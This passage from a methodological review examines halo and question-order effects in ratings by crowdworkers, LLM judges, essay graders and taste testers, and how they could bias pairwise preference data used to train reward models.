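The average scores hardly changed. The last two rows suggest that a general reluctance to give extreme scores could explain part of the result. Workers who scored everything together chose 3 and 4 more often, so their scores differed less between texts as well as between criteria. But variance fell more across criteria (37% and 28%) than across texts (21% and 11%), so this reluctance probably doesn't explain the whole result.

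A more serious problem is that Ito and Kashima released the separate tasks on different days, so a worker might have scored a review's coherence and its readability days apart. As with the Italian students' two questionnaires, answers from different days agree less well than answers from one sitting, which adds variance to the separate ratings even if there is no halo effect. This may account for some of the difference between the conditions.

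Workers also chose their own tasks, and many took part in both conditions (137 of the 549 who rated reviews and 262 of the 589 who rated profiles). Ito and Kashima contradict themselves about which condition ran first. If the separate tasks came second, workers who did both already knew all five criteria and may have had them all in mind, which would make the halo effect look smaller than it is. If the separate tasks came first, these workers had more practice by the time they scored everything together. The halo effect is probably real, since the difference is large and appears in both sets of texts, but the experiment doesn't reliably estimate its size.

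It also provides little evidence about overall judgments. "Overall" was one of the five shuffled criteria, and Ito and Kashima did not test separately whether its scores changed. They found that scores for the same text became more alike when workers gave them together, but not whether the overall score moved toward the others or the others moved toward it.

Similarly, an earlier experiment by Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) found that ratings of computer-generated text on different criteria were less correlated when crowdworkers gave them in separate tasks. But separate tasks cost more, which helps explain why most developers put every criterion on one form. Ito and Kashima, for example, paid 10 cents for five separate ratings of a text and 5 cents for all five together.

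### Correcting for a halo effect afterwards

If separate ratings are too expensive, a statistical model might remove the halo effect from joint ones. Ito and Kashima began with a model in which the score that worker *j* gives text *i* on criterion *m* varies randomly around

t(i) + q(i, m) + b(j) + c(m)

Here t is the general quality of the text, q is how much better or worse the text is on this criterion, b is the worker's generosity, and c is how generously people score the criterion. This model treats five high scores from one worker as five independent pieces of evidence that the text is good.

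The extended model replaces t(i) + b(j) with the worker's impression of that particular text. The impression varies around t(i) + b(j) with a variance of 1, and it affects all five scores. If the remaining noise in each score has a variance of 0.5, the average of one worker's five scores has an error variance of 0.5/5 = 0.1 in the first model and 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 in the extended model. A single score in the extended model has an error variance of 1.5, so the four extra scores add little. One score from each of two workers is better, with an error variance of 0.75.

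Ito and Kashima also tried versions with the same noise for every criterion, with or without the impression. They gave each version the joint ratings of five to ten workers and tested how well it predicted the ranking of the texts in the separate ratings. The full model predicted general quality better than the basic one in all six tests on reviews and in five of the six on profiles. With ten workers, the correlation rose from .31 to .60 for reviews and from .74 to .82 for profiles.

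The results for individual criteria were mixed. On the "overall" criterion, the full model did worse than the basic model in four of the six tests on profiles. The version that added only the impression beat the basic model in 11 of 12 tests across both sets of texts, so the shared impression seems to be the useful addition. The figures are unstable, though: the basic model predicted the general quality of reviews slightly worse with ten workers than with five, probably because the workers came from small pools (19 people for reviews, 23 for profiles). The test also assumes that the separate ratings are correct, but workers who see only one criterion can still judge it by their general impression of the text.

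### Criterion scores from LLM judges

An LLM judge writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and everything written so far. If the judge gives response B a 2 for accuracy on a form, that 2 is part of the input when it later scores clarity, whereas a person may have forgotten the earlier score by then.

Developers can remove this influence by asking about each criterion in a separate call, because the model has no memory of the other calls. This makes the experiment much cleaner than with people, who may remember other tasks. But the judge still reads the whole response every time, so its score for accuracy can depend on tone.

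*Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested for this second kind of influence using texts that people had already scored on several criteria, such as news summaries and short stories. For each criterion, Li and Chaturvedi separated the texts that had scored about as well on it as on the others from those that had scored much better or worse. The moon task's response B would belong to the second group for accuracy, because its other qualities are so much better. If other qualities influence a judge's accuracy scores, those scores should agree less well with people's scores in the second group. Li and Chaturvedi therefore measured dependence as the difference between the two groups in the correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores.

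Li and Chaturvedi checked in two ways whether people had simply been careless in scoring the texts with unusual human scores, which would make any judge agree with those scores less. First, human annotators agreed with each other about equally well in both groups of texts. Second, a method that checks each claim in a summary against the source, and so should hardly respond to style, had a gap of only .05 to .06, which was not statistically significant. An ordinary LLM judge scoring the same criterion had gaps of .12 to .22.

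All ten of the models that they tested showed significant dependence on at least some criteria, even when they scored one criterion per call. For three of the models, Li and Chaturvedi also tried several variations. These are the average gaps, with lower figures meaning less dependence:

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion per call | .183 | .161 | .164 |
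| One per call, with an instruction to ignore the others | .186 | .163 | .161 |
| All criteria in one call | .189 | .152 | .205 |
| One per call, with irrelevant reasoning removed | .164 | .142 | .139 |

Asking about all the criteria at once made the dependence clearly worse for only one model and slightly reduced it for another. Telling the judge to ignore the other criteria made almost no difference. The most effective method was to have the model delete irrelevant points from its reasoning, such as a remark about coherence when scoring relevance, and then score the text again. This removed only about a tenth of the gap for two models and a seventh for the third. Most of the dependence therefore seems to arise while the judge reads the text, not from the scores it has already written.

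Sunkavalli got a more encouraging result by having models score each criterion in a separate call. Twelve models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on the five competencies of ENEM, the national school-leaving exam. To separate the halo effect from real associations between competencies, Sunkavalli fitted a model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency, and then correlated the residuals. These correlations averaged .26 and ranged from .15 to .49 across judges. When six cheaper models scored each competency in a separate call, their median correlation fell from .31 to .16, with decreases for five of the six. Unlike most of the study, this test was not planned in advance.

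The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the measures differ. An LLM judge's answers vary from call to call, and a call that happens to be generous can raise all five scores together. That would add to Sunkavalli's leftover correlations, and separate calls would remove it. Li and Chaturvedi's measure should rise only if the text's other qualities pull the score toward them. Separate calls may therefore remove the random variation that scores share but leave much of the influence of the judge's general impression. Removing that variation would still help a developer who wants to know which quality a chatbot lacks.

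It is unclear whether LLM judges show more of a halo effect than people do, and Sunkavalli regards the question as open. Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that they might, but it used different essays and criteria for judges and people. A later comparison, which used the same essays and traits for both, found a smaller halo effect in the judges. On one set of essays, the judges' median was .19, while two trained human raters had .36 and .47. On another, the judges' median was .37, while the human raters had .53 and .59. But the human figures had been between .00 and .26 when Sunkavalli analyzed the same people's ratings without the judges, so these numbers depend heavily on who else is in the analysis.

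### Question order in LLM labels

Asking two questions together can also change the average answer. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The models gave the two labels in separate calls or in one call, with either question first. The researchers also varied whether models saw one tweet or six at a time and whether they had to state their confidence, and ran every combination three times.

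Asking both questions in one call, with the offensive-language question first, raised the share of tweets that models marked as offensive by an average of 2.7 percentage points and the share they marked as hate speech by 2.3 points. With the hate-speech question first, the average changes were +1.1 and −0.7 points. The effects varied widely between models, and the averages were no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for this variation. With the offensive-language question first, the change in the share marked as hate speech ranged from −5.5 points for GPT-4o-mini to +11.7 for Mistral Large 3.

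The Mistral result seems to be a true order effect. With hate speech first, the joint call changed the model's hate speech labels by only 0.4 points, so seeing both questions together made little difference. The labels changed when the model had already written an answer about offensive language. In GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, the joint call lowered hate speech labels whichever question came first.

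The labelers in the earlier experiment with one or two screens rated the same tweets as the models. The share they marked as offensive was about 6 points lower when both questions appeared together, whereas the models' share rose on average. A developer therefore can't use an experiment on human raters to predict how a particular LLM judge will respond to the same form. Running the judge repeatedly on one form won't reveal the form's effect either. Median kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was .91 between repeated runs but .76 between different forms.

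The order of criteria within a longer rubric can matter too. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had four OpenAI models score a description of a new business on ten criteria from 0 to 100, repeating each condition 30 times. Scoring all ten criteria in one call, instead of one per call, significantly changed 31 of the 40 scores (ten for each model), most of them by less than 10 points.

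Camuffo and colleagues then rearranged the criteria on the joint form. This changed all ten scores for the two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but only five for GPT-5 and four for GPT-5-mini. Newer models may be less sensitive to the order of criteria, though four models from one company are weak evidence for a trend. Their distance measure has no direction, so it doesn't show whether scores moved closer together, as they would in a halo effect. All 30 repetitions used the same business description, so they show that the shifts for this business were not random noise, but another business might produce different ones.

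### The overall verdict of an LLM judge

The results so far concern ratings or labels on individual criteria. Developers who train a reward model on an LLM judge's choices care more about its overall verdict, which two studies compare with the judge's own criterion scores. In the earlier study, *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), four judges compared chatbots' responses on the Arena Hard benchmark. The judges stated a preference on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, and overall. Across the chatbots, the correlation with overall scores was .999 for style, .88 for correctness and .11 for conciseness.

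The correlation for style doesn't by itself show that style decided the verdicts, but the researchers also altered the best-performing chatbot's responses. When they inserted a factual error into each response, the chatbot's overall score fell by 13%. When they had a model rewrite the responses in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone without changing the facts, the score fell by 96%. Tone clearly affected the verdict, and more than errors did. But the responses themselves had changed, so the judge might have scored them the same way without being asked about style.

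The later study looks at individual verdicts. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), judges compared two responses on the same five criteria, considered how much each criterion should count, and then gave a verdict, all in one answer. This is criteria-first order, with every score still in the model's input when it reaches the verdict. The researchers then tried to predict the verdict from the five scores, allowing for curves and for interactions between criteria. These are the shares of the variation in verdicts that they could not explain:

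| Judge | Unexplained variation in the verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

If the judges had added up their own scores, these figures would be close to zero. The tweet experiment suggests that an earlier score can influence a later one, but a judge's verdict doesn't have to follow the scores in its input. Some of the unexplained variation may be a technical artifact, because the scoring program recorded "no preference" whenever it couldn't find a judge's answer. The judges are also old and mostly small by current standards, and GPT-4o-mini already followed its own scores much more closely than the others did.

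The near-perfect correlation for style (.999) is compatible with the large unexplained shares because it compares chatbots after averaging over hundreds of prompts, which cancels most of the noise in individual verdicts. Similarly, in the later study, GPT-4o-mini's criterion scores left a quarter of the variation unexplained in individual comparisons, but explained practically all of it once the researchers had converted the verdicts into a ranking of chatbots. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so agreement at the level of rankings is little reassurance about its training data.

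The judges also distinguished poorly between the criteria. The chatbot rankings for most pairs of criteria correlated above .93, which looks like a strong halo effect, although better chatbots may really be better at nearly everything. When the researchers asked about the criteria one at a time, the raw scores changed considerably but the chatbots stayed in much the same order. That comparison again covers only the criterion scores, so it doesn't show whether the judges would have given different overall verdicts if nobody had asked them about the criteria.

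Camuffo and colleagues come closest to testing this. Two of their ten criteria, "Potential to Invest" and "Viability", resemble an overall judgment and come last on the list. A model that scored one of them in a separate call had no earlier scores to draw on, like a rater in an overall-only control. On the joint form, it had normally scored the more specific criteria first. Scores for "Potential to Invest" differed between the two conditions by 14 points with GPT-4o and 2.6 points with GPT-5, but did not differ significantly with the two smaller models. Scores for "Viability" differed by 2.5 to 6.1 points with every model except GPT-5. Answering specific questions can therefore change an LLM judge's general score for a single text, at least in some models. A judge that compares two texts might shift both scores equally and still pick the same winner.

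## Which order effects can change a pairwise choice

Most of the survey experiments measured how people rate a single thing, such as their life or a government agency, whereas reward models learn mainly from comparisons between two responses. Some order effects raise or lower the ratings of both responses by the same amount, so they don't change which response is preferred, but others can reverse the preference.

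### The overall judgment as a weighted sum

Suppose that a rater's overall opinion of response A is a weighted sum of its qualities, as the rater sees them:

V(A) = g + w₁q₁(A) + w₂q₂(A) + …

Here q₁(A) could be A's accuracy and w₁ how much accuracy counts, with all the weights adding up to 1. The term g is the rater's general leniency, which is the same for every response. A choice between A and B depends on the difference between the two opinions:

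V(A) − V(B) = w₁[q₁(A) − q₁(B)] + w₂[q₂(A) − q₂(B)] + …

Leniency has dropped out. Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the share of raters who choose A.

As an illustration, take an invented pair in which A scores 5 on accuracy and 2 on readability, while B scores 3 and 5. The table compares raters who were never asked about criteria with two ways in which rating the criteria first might affect them:

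| | Weight of accuracy | Weight of readability | A | B | Raters who choose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No criterion questions | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 27% |
| Accuracy gains weight | 0.7 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 62% |
| Accuracy left out, as already reported | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5% |

The same criterion question can therefore turn a clear win for B into either a win for A or a much larger win for B. The 5% figure holds only if readability takes all the weight. If raters drop accuracy but keep readability's weight at 0.6, B leads by 1.8 instead of 3, and 14% choose A.

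These percentages follow from the model's assumptions, including weights that nobody has measured. The model is also crude, since some raters may treat any factual error as disqualifying, however readable the response. But it is enough to separate order effects that could matter for preference data from those that couldn't.

### Shifts that cancel out

Suppose scoring the criteria puts raters in a generous mood and adds half a point to their opinion of every response. In the example, A rises to 3.7 and B to 4.7, so B still leads by 1.0 and 27% of raters still choose A. A reward model trained on these choices learns the same thing it would have learned without the criterion questions.

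The survey of Danish grant recipients may have found an effect of this kind, because overall ratings rose but their correlations with the specific ratings hardly changed. Shifts in average ratings are the best-supported order effects in the survey literature, but alone they are weak evidence that question order changes a pairwise choice.

Comparing items in pairs can remove large differences in leniency between raters. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged aesthetic quality both by scoring items singly and by comparing pairs. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their shares of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. They agreed more closely with the group's ranking when they compared pairs. The study didn't vary question order, so it doesn't test whether a shift caused by criterion questions would cancel in the same way.

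The shift also cancels only if it is equal for both responses, and it may not be. Mehr and Simmons (2024), in *How Does Rating Specific Features of an Experience Alter Consumers' Overall Evaluations*, found that people gave flawed experiences higher overall ratings when the form also had them rate specific aspects, such as a restaurant's food and service. The increase averaged about 0.3 points on a five-star scale. Rating specific aspects did not raise the overall ratings of experiences without flaws.

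If that lift carried over to a comparison, it would help the worse response. If a flawless response leads a flawed one by 0.5 and 62% of raters choose it, a lift of 0.3 for the flawed response alone would cut the lead to 0.2 and the share to 55%. But Mehr and Simmons studied ratings of one experience at a time. They attribute the lift to people's reluctance to be negative twice, and a rater choosing between two chatbot responses has less reason to be kind to either.

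Scoring a criterion can also change what raters notice. If they missed B's inaccuracies and assumed an accuracy score of 5, B would lead by 1.8 and only 14% would choose A. If scoring accuracy makes them check, they lower that score to 3 and A's share rises to 27%, with no change in leniency or in the weights. This effect doesn't cancel out between the responses either, because only B contains the errors.

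### When a change of weights matters

In the example, A's lead is 5*w* − 3, where *w* is the weight of accuracy, so the two responses tie when *w* is 0.6. Raters who start at 0.55 would switch to A after a small increase in *w*, while raters who start at 0.2 would switch only if *w* more than tripled.

As long as all the weights are positive, changing them can reverse a choice only when each response is better at something. If A is better than B by the same margin on every quality, changing the weights has no effect. In the moon task, both responses scored 4 for clarity, so extra weight on clarity would leave less for accuracy and tone, on which they differ, and bring the choice closer to 50–50.

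Question order is also more likely to change the choice when the two responses are close. Adding 0.5 to A's lead raises its share from 50% to 62% if the responses were level, but only from 95% to 97% if A was already ahead by 3. Some researchers discard close pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs where participants had called one response "much better", because those who had said "slightly better" were too inconsistent when they repeated the task. This filter should remove many of the pairs in which question order could reverse the choice, though question order might also affect which pairs pass it.

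Guidelines can limit how far the weights move. Raters for HelpSteer2 had to put following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to settle trade-offs in that order. If only one response was correct, they were supposed to rate it "much better". When raters follow such rules, scoring accuracy first can do little to change how much weight they give it. It can have more effect in a task like the moon explanation, where the only instruction is to say which response is better.

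If raters' weights changed across many pairs, the reward model would learn the new weights, provided it can recognize accuracy and readability in a text. The chatbot might then find a style that is one point more readable but one point less accurate. With weights of 0.4 for accuracy and 0.6 for readability, the reward rises by 0.2, so training encourages the style. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the reward falls by 0.4, so training discourages it. If raters ignore accuracy altogether, the reward rises by a full point because errors don't reduce it.

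### The order in which raters fill in the scores

A form can have raters score both responses on accuracy, then both on readability, and so on. With this layout, the first criterion may produce an early favorite. Carlson, Meloy and Russo (2006), in *Leader-Driven Primacy*, gave people information about two equally attractive brands and used the first items to put one brand ahead. People then judged the later information in that brand's favor, and more of them chose that brand. The effect also occurred when one brand was inferior.

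*Predecisional distortion of product information* reports that people favor an early leader even when they don't have to choose, because they form a preference anyway. So leaving the choice until the end of the form wouldn't prevent them from favoring the early leader.

In the worked example, A leads after the accuracy question. If that lead makes raters score A's readability at 3 instead of 2, they choose A 40% of the time instead of 27%, with the weights still at 0.4 and 0.6. If readability comes first, B leads, and raters who then give B's accuracy an extra point choose A 20% of the time. Both figures are invented, and the real effect may be smaller for AI responses because raters have usually read both responses before they score anything, while the people in these experiments received the information one attribute at a time. Experience may also reduce the effect. In *Improving Preference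 Assessment*, Carlson and Bond (2006) limited such effects by showing people the range of attribute levels in advance, and a rater who has judged hundreds of responses already knows the range.

Carlson, Meloy and Russo reduced the bias by having people consider one brand at a time. On a rating form, the equivalent is to score A completely before starting on B. *Command A* (2025) describes a similar procedure for evaluating a Cohere language model. Raters scored each of two responses from 1 to 5, could mark common faults, and then stated their preference.

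This layout also has a weakness, because raters can use the first response as the standard for the other. *Cost Conscious?*, a study of how seeing the price first affects shoppers, cites earlier research in which people used the first options they saw as a benchmark for the rest. If raters see A's 5 for accuracy first, B's 3 might look closer to a 2.5. With the original weights, A's share would then rise from 27% to 31%. If they see B's 5 for readability first instead, A's 2 might look like a 1.5, and A's share would fall from 27% to 21%.

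Shuffling the responses, as the Command A team did, balances the two cases, and A's average share is 26%, almost what it was without an order effect. Even without shuffling, the reward model couldn't learn to prefer whichever response came second, because it scores each response separately, without information about their order. But the order might coincide with something visible in the text. For example, if a stronger chatbot always wrote the second response, an advantage for second place would look like an advantage for that chatbot's style.

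### Choosing in line with earlier scores

A rater who has just given B the higher total may feel obliged to choose B, or may find that easier than thinking again. Feldman and Lynch (1988), in *Self-Generated Validity and Other Effects of Measurement*, explained how a survey can create the relationships it is supposed to measure. When people have no ready answer to a question, they may build one from the answers they have just given. The two answers then agree, and a researcher may conclude that the first attitude explains the second, even though the questionnaire created the link. Feldman and Lynch expected this mainly when nothing more informative comes to mind.

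The closest test of this theory on a choice between two options comes from field experiments during the 1988 and 1992 American presidential campaigns, reported in *Capturing and Creating Public Opinion in Survey Research* (Simmons and colleagues, 1993). Voters who had backed one of the candidates in a primary did not base their voting intention on their earlier survey answers, but other voters seemed to construct theirs from those answers. Both groups seemed to construct their opinions on specific issues, though less so as the election approached.

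Raters who have only just read two responses have nothing like a primary vote to rely on, so they are more like the uncommitted voters. They can, however, reread the responses before choosing, which gives them better information than the scores alone. Raters who know little about the subject may gain less from rereading. In *Question-order effects in market research*, which covered an unfamiliar bicycle brand and several real brands of running shoes, people with little product knowledge tended to base their overall evaluation on the attribute they had just rated.

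Matching the overall choice to the scores is different from giving accuracy more weight because it is fresh in mind. A rater who adds up the scores gives every criterion the same weight, even if they care about some more than others. In the moon task, B wins 16 to 15, even if the rater would otherwise have picked A because of B's error. The weights then depend on which criteria are listed. If the developer split tone into warmth and politeness, B's friendly manner would count twice, and its lead would probably grow.

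When raters' scores agree with their choices, the raters may have adjusted the scores to fit the choices. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) had people choose between two job offers and measured their opinions of the offers' attributes before, during and after the decision. As people decided, they rated the attributes of the offer they eventually chose more highly and those of the rejected offer lower. If raters did the same on a form, their scores would be wrong, but they would still record the choice they would have made anyway, so a reward model trained on choices alone would not be harmed.

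### Why predictable choices aren't necessarily better

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs without answering any criterion questions, and adding up criterion scores would pick the same winner in 70 of them. If the raters scored the criteria first, strong pressure to be consistent might lead them to follow their scores in all 100 pairs. The scores would then predict every choice instead of 70%, but 30 choices would differ from what the raters would have preferred without the criterion questions. If raters followed their scores in only half of the 30 conflicting pairs, the scores would predict 85% of the choices, and 15 choices would differ.

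If rating criteria first leads people to choose by a simple scoring rule, a reward model would predict new choices from the same form more accurately, because such a rule is easier to learn than a mixture of considerations that the form never mentions. A developer might mistake this for better data. For people who had never seen the form, the model's predictions could be no better than before, or worse.

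Accuracy can also rise because scoring the criteria makes raters more attentive. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that multiplies the reward difference by the rater's commitment to the task, which is 0 for someone who answers at random and 1 for an ideal rater. If the true difference is 1, raters with a commitment of 0.5 pick the better response 62% of the time, and the reward model learns a difference of only 0.5. If scoring the criteria raises their commitment to 1, they pick it 73% of the time, and the model learns the true difference. Their choices become more predictable even though their preferences haven't changed. Accuracy on data from the same form therefore doesn't show whether raters were careful or copied their scores.

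No experiment has measured how many choices raters change to match criterion scores, but there is evidence that scores and choices often disagree when people give them independently. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had 13 people score single responses from 1 to 7 and another 13 compare the same responses in 500 pairs. The two methods gave the same result, counting ties, for 41% of the pairs. When neither method produced a tie, the winners differed about a third of the time. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people, and the scores were for overall quality, not for criteria. Even so, requiring choices to match scores could change many answers.

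Bansal and colleagues also found that a reward model's success can depend on how people evaluate it. They trained some reward models on scores from GPT-3.5-Turbo and others on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a small chatbot. When people compared these picks with a reference model's responses, the comparison-trained models won 45.1% of the time and the score-trained ones 39.2%. When people scored the responses instead, the score-trained models came out about a point ahead, which could easily be chance. A developer who uses the same form of feedback for training and testing could therefore see an advantage that wouldn't appear with another form.

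Consumer research shows that asking people questions can strengthen the link between what they say and what they do. *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?* compares consumers who had answered a survey about their purchase intentions with similar consumers who hadn't. In three large field studies, the correlation between intentions and later purchases was on average 58% greater among those surveyed. A company that studied only surveyed consumers would overestimate how well intentions predict what everyone else buys. Most chatbot users are like the unsurveyed consumers, since they never score a response for accuracy before deciding whether they like it.

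The stronger link may also be confined to neighboring questions. *Question order effects in partial least squares path modelling* analyzes two waves of an annual satisfaction survey, with the questions in a different order each time. When the attribute questions came first, attribute ratings explained more of people's satisfaction with the broader area, but satisfaction with the areas did not explain overall satisfaction any better. The two orders were used in different years, so other changes could have contributed.

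The more closely raters keep their choices in line with their scores, the less a reward model can learn from the choices beyond what the scores already contain. Wang and colleagues tried converting differences between HelpSteer scores into preferences, but in their early experiments these preferences were comparatively poor training data for Bradley–Terry models. They suspected that scores miss distinctions that raters can make when they compare two responses directly.

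## Experiments from essay scoring and taste tests

Schools and food companies had to choose the order of rating questions long before AI developers did. Essay graders often give a paper one overall score plus separate scores for qualities such as organization. Tasters rate how much they like a product and how sweet or bitter it is. Researchers in both fields have compared asking for the specific ratings first with asking for the overall rating first, and some have added a control condition that asks only for the overall rating.

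### An experiment with 257 essays

The National Writing Project, an American network for writing teachers, found in a 2008 survey that 46 states tested students' writing. Of these, 32 gave overall scores, 21 gave criterion scores and seven gave both. Graders who give both usually start with the overall score, so that they judge the whole before its parts. Singer and LeMahieu (2011), in *The Effect of Scoring Order on the Independence of Holistic and Analytic Scores*, tested whether the order affects the scores.

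The network had collected more than 7,500 pieces of student writing to find out whether its courses for teachers worked. In 2005, it brought experienced teachers together to score the writing. Singer and LeMahieu drew 257 papers by students in grades 6 to 8, covering the full range of quality. Raters used a six-point scale to score overall quality and six criteria: ideas, organization, voice, sentence fluency, word choice and conventions (grammar, spelling and punctuation).

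Every paper went to four groups of raters. In one group, 28 teachers gave the overall score and then the criterion scores. Six teachers gave the criterion scores first, five gave only the overall score, and eight gave only the criterion scores. The 34 teachers who gave both kinds of score trained together in one room, and the organizers picked the six criteria-first raters from them at random. The other 13 worked three months later in a different place, with the same trainers and sample papers. Two raters in each group scored each paper, and Singer and LeMahieu averaged their scores, bringing in a third rater if the two were more than a point apart. These were the results:

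| | Criteria first | Overall first | Only one kind of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.00 | 2.77 | 2.79 |
| Ideas | 3.22 | 2.89 | 2.88 |
| Organization | 2.99 | 2.70 | 2.61 |
| Voice | 3.38 | 3.08 | 3.04 |
| Sentence fluency | 3.09 | 2.82 | 2.65 |
| Word choice | 3.06 | 2.80 | 2.75 |
| Conventions | 2.93 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Average of the six criteria | 3.11 | 2.86 | 2.81 |

Criteria-first raters gave significantly higher scores than the other groups on everything except conventions. Overall-first raters gave overall scores almost identical to those of the overall-only control group. Singer and LeMahieu concluded that graders who need both kinds of score should give the overall score first.

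### The satisficing explanation

Singer and LeMahieu attribute the higher scores to satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for deciding once you have enough information instead of collecting all of it. In their account, a teacher reads a paper for evidence that it has reached a certain level and stops looking once there is enough. Looking for strengths tends to produce a higher score than looking for faults. Raters who score six criteria search six times, so they have more chances to find something that deserves credit. By the time they give the overall score, they have gathered a lot of favorable evidence.

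Eight raters thought aloud as they scored, and some of their remarks fit this account. One criteria-first rater described going with the higher score when a paper seemed to lean that way. Another said that adding the overall score at the end felt "like icing on the cake". One transcript had two single-spaced pages of reasoning about the criteria, followed by one sentence about the overall score. The result for conventions also fits, because raters judge conventions largely by spotting errors, which gives them less opportunity for a generous search.

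The remarks suggest that raters decide on the overall score quickly after scoring the criteria, probably by drawing on those scores. High criterion scores would then lead to a high overall score, but this doesn't explain why the criterion scores were high.

If repeated searching raises scores, the raters who scored only the criteria should have given scores as high as the criteria-first raters did, since they also made six searches and no earlier question could have influenced them. Instead, they gave ideas an average of 2.88, against 3.22 in the criteria-first group, and averaged 2.81 across all six criteria, against 3.11. Their scores were much closer to those of the overall-first raters, who averaged 2.86.

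Before the overall question, criteria-first and criteria-only raters did the same task. Both read a paper and scored it on six criteria, yet the criteria-first raters already gave scores 0.30 points higher. Question order could have caused this only if knowing that they would give an overall score afterwards affected their ratings. It is hard to see why that knowledge would raise their scores for a criterion such as word choice.

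### Were the six raters just lenient?

A simpler explanation is that the six criteria-first raters happened to be lenient. If so, their criterion scores give a rough measure of their leniency, which we can subtract from their overall scores. They scored the criteria 0.30 points higher than the criteria-only group did, and overall quality 0.21 points higher than the overall-only group did. After the subtraction, their overall scores are 0.09 points lower than the overall-only group's. Compared with the overall-first raters, they scored the criteria 0.25 points higher and overall quality 0.23 points higher, so their adjusted overall scores are 0.02 points lower.

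The subtraction assumes that lenient raters are equally lenient about everything, and that overall-first raters didn't adjust their criterion scores to fit the overall score they had already given. Some felt pressure to adjust them, and one said she had to remind herself that "the scores did not have to match". Still, neither comparison shows a rise in the overall score that could be due to question order.

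The p-values for the six significant differences were all below .0005, but the six teachers may still have been lenient raters. The analysis treated the 257 papers as the sample, so it is evidence that the gap would probably reappear if the same teachers scored different papers, but not that it would reappear with six different teachers. If teachers' average scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between the average of six teachers and the average of 28 has a standard error of about 0.13, and chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.23 about 9% of the time. Picking the six at random prevents deliberate selection, but a group that small can easily include a few generous graders.

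Training should have reduced such differences, but the standard for agreement was loose. Raters in both orders agreed 95% of the time, with scores one point apart on the six-point scale counted as agreement. A teacher who was consistently half a point more generous than everyone else would usually have met that standard.

Leniency and satisficing both predict that scores for conventions would differ least, because clear rules leave a lenient rater about as little discretion as a satisficing one. The result for conventions therefore doesn't count against the leniency explanation, even though a lenient rater might be expected to forgive spelling mistakes too.

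Even if criteria-first order raises overall scores by 0.2 points on average, it would change which of two essays wins only if it raised one essay's score more than the other's. Every group scored every essay, so the data could show whether the scoring order affected the essays' ranking, but Singer and LeMahieu report only average scores and agreement between raters. Their advice to start with the overall score may still be sensible, and following it takes no extra work, but the experiment is weak evidence that criteria-first order changes the overall score.

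### Adding questions to a taste test

In a taste test, people usually rate how much they like a product, often on a nine-point scale. Companies add questions about flavor and texture to find out why, much as AI developers ask about accuracy and clarity. Three formats are common. In a checklist, known as check-all-that-apply or CATA, people tick words such as "sweet" or "fruity". On an intensity scale, they rate how sweet the product is. On a just-about-right scale, they mark whether it is too sweet, not sweet enough or about right. The just-about-right scale is the most like a criterion rating because people judge the sweetness rather than describe it.

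Food researchers have argued for decades about whether tasters should rate their liking before or after they rate a food's attributes. *‘Liking then CATA’ or ‘CATA then liking’?*, a report on four wine tastings, quotes Moskowitz's observation from 2004 that either order is open to criticism. People who rate the attributes first may base their liking on those ratings, and people who rate their liking first may choose attribute ratings that justify it.

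An early experiment on the problem used chocolate mousse, and later articles disagree about what it found. Earthy, MacFie and Hedderley (1997) report in the abstract of *Effect of Question Order on Sensory Perception and Preference in Central Location Trials* that asking sensory questions significantly affected overall preference ratings, and that the position of the preference question also mattered. The wine article summarizes the same experiment as showing no clear difference between the two orders. Galiñanes Plaza, Saulais and Delarue (2022), in *Hedonic response sensitivity to variations in the evaluation task and culinary preparation*, cite it as a case in which the order changed people's liking.

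The abstract agrees better with the second summary. Both summaries could be right if question order affected liking differently for different mousses, with no consistent direction. The abstract gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect, so the experiment is evidence that question order can affect liking, but not that it usually raises or lowers it.

In *Question on IPM*, Lê, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 60 people into groups that scored their overall liking of lemon juices either before or after rating four attributes, such as sourness and pulp. The order had no significant effect on liking across the six juices, but with only about 30 people per order, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

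### Checklists and scales

Checklists are thought to bias liking scores less than scales do. Jaeger, Giacalone and colleagues (2013), in *Investigation of bias of hedonic scores*, tested this in nine studies of beer, tea, fresh fruit, crackers, savory dips and flavored water, comparing checklists with intensity scales, just-about-right scales and questions about how much people liked each attribute. They found only "weak and transient" signs that checklists biased liking, whether or not people liked the products. Jaeger and Ares (2014), in *Lack of evidence that concurrent sensory product characterisation using CATA questions bias hedonic scores*, ran six more studies with over 700 people and found no bias. However, most of the words on their lists were positive, so the lists gave people little reason to think about a product's faults.

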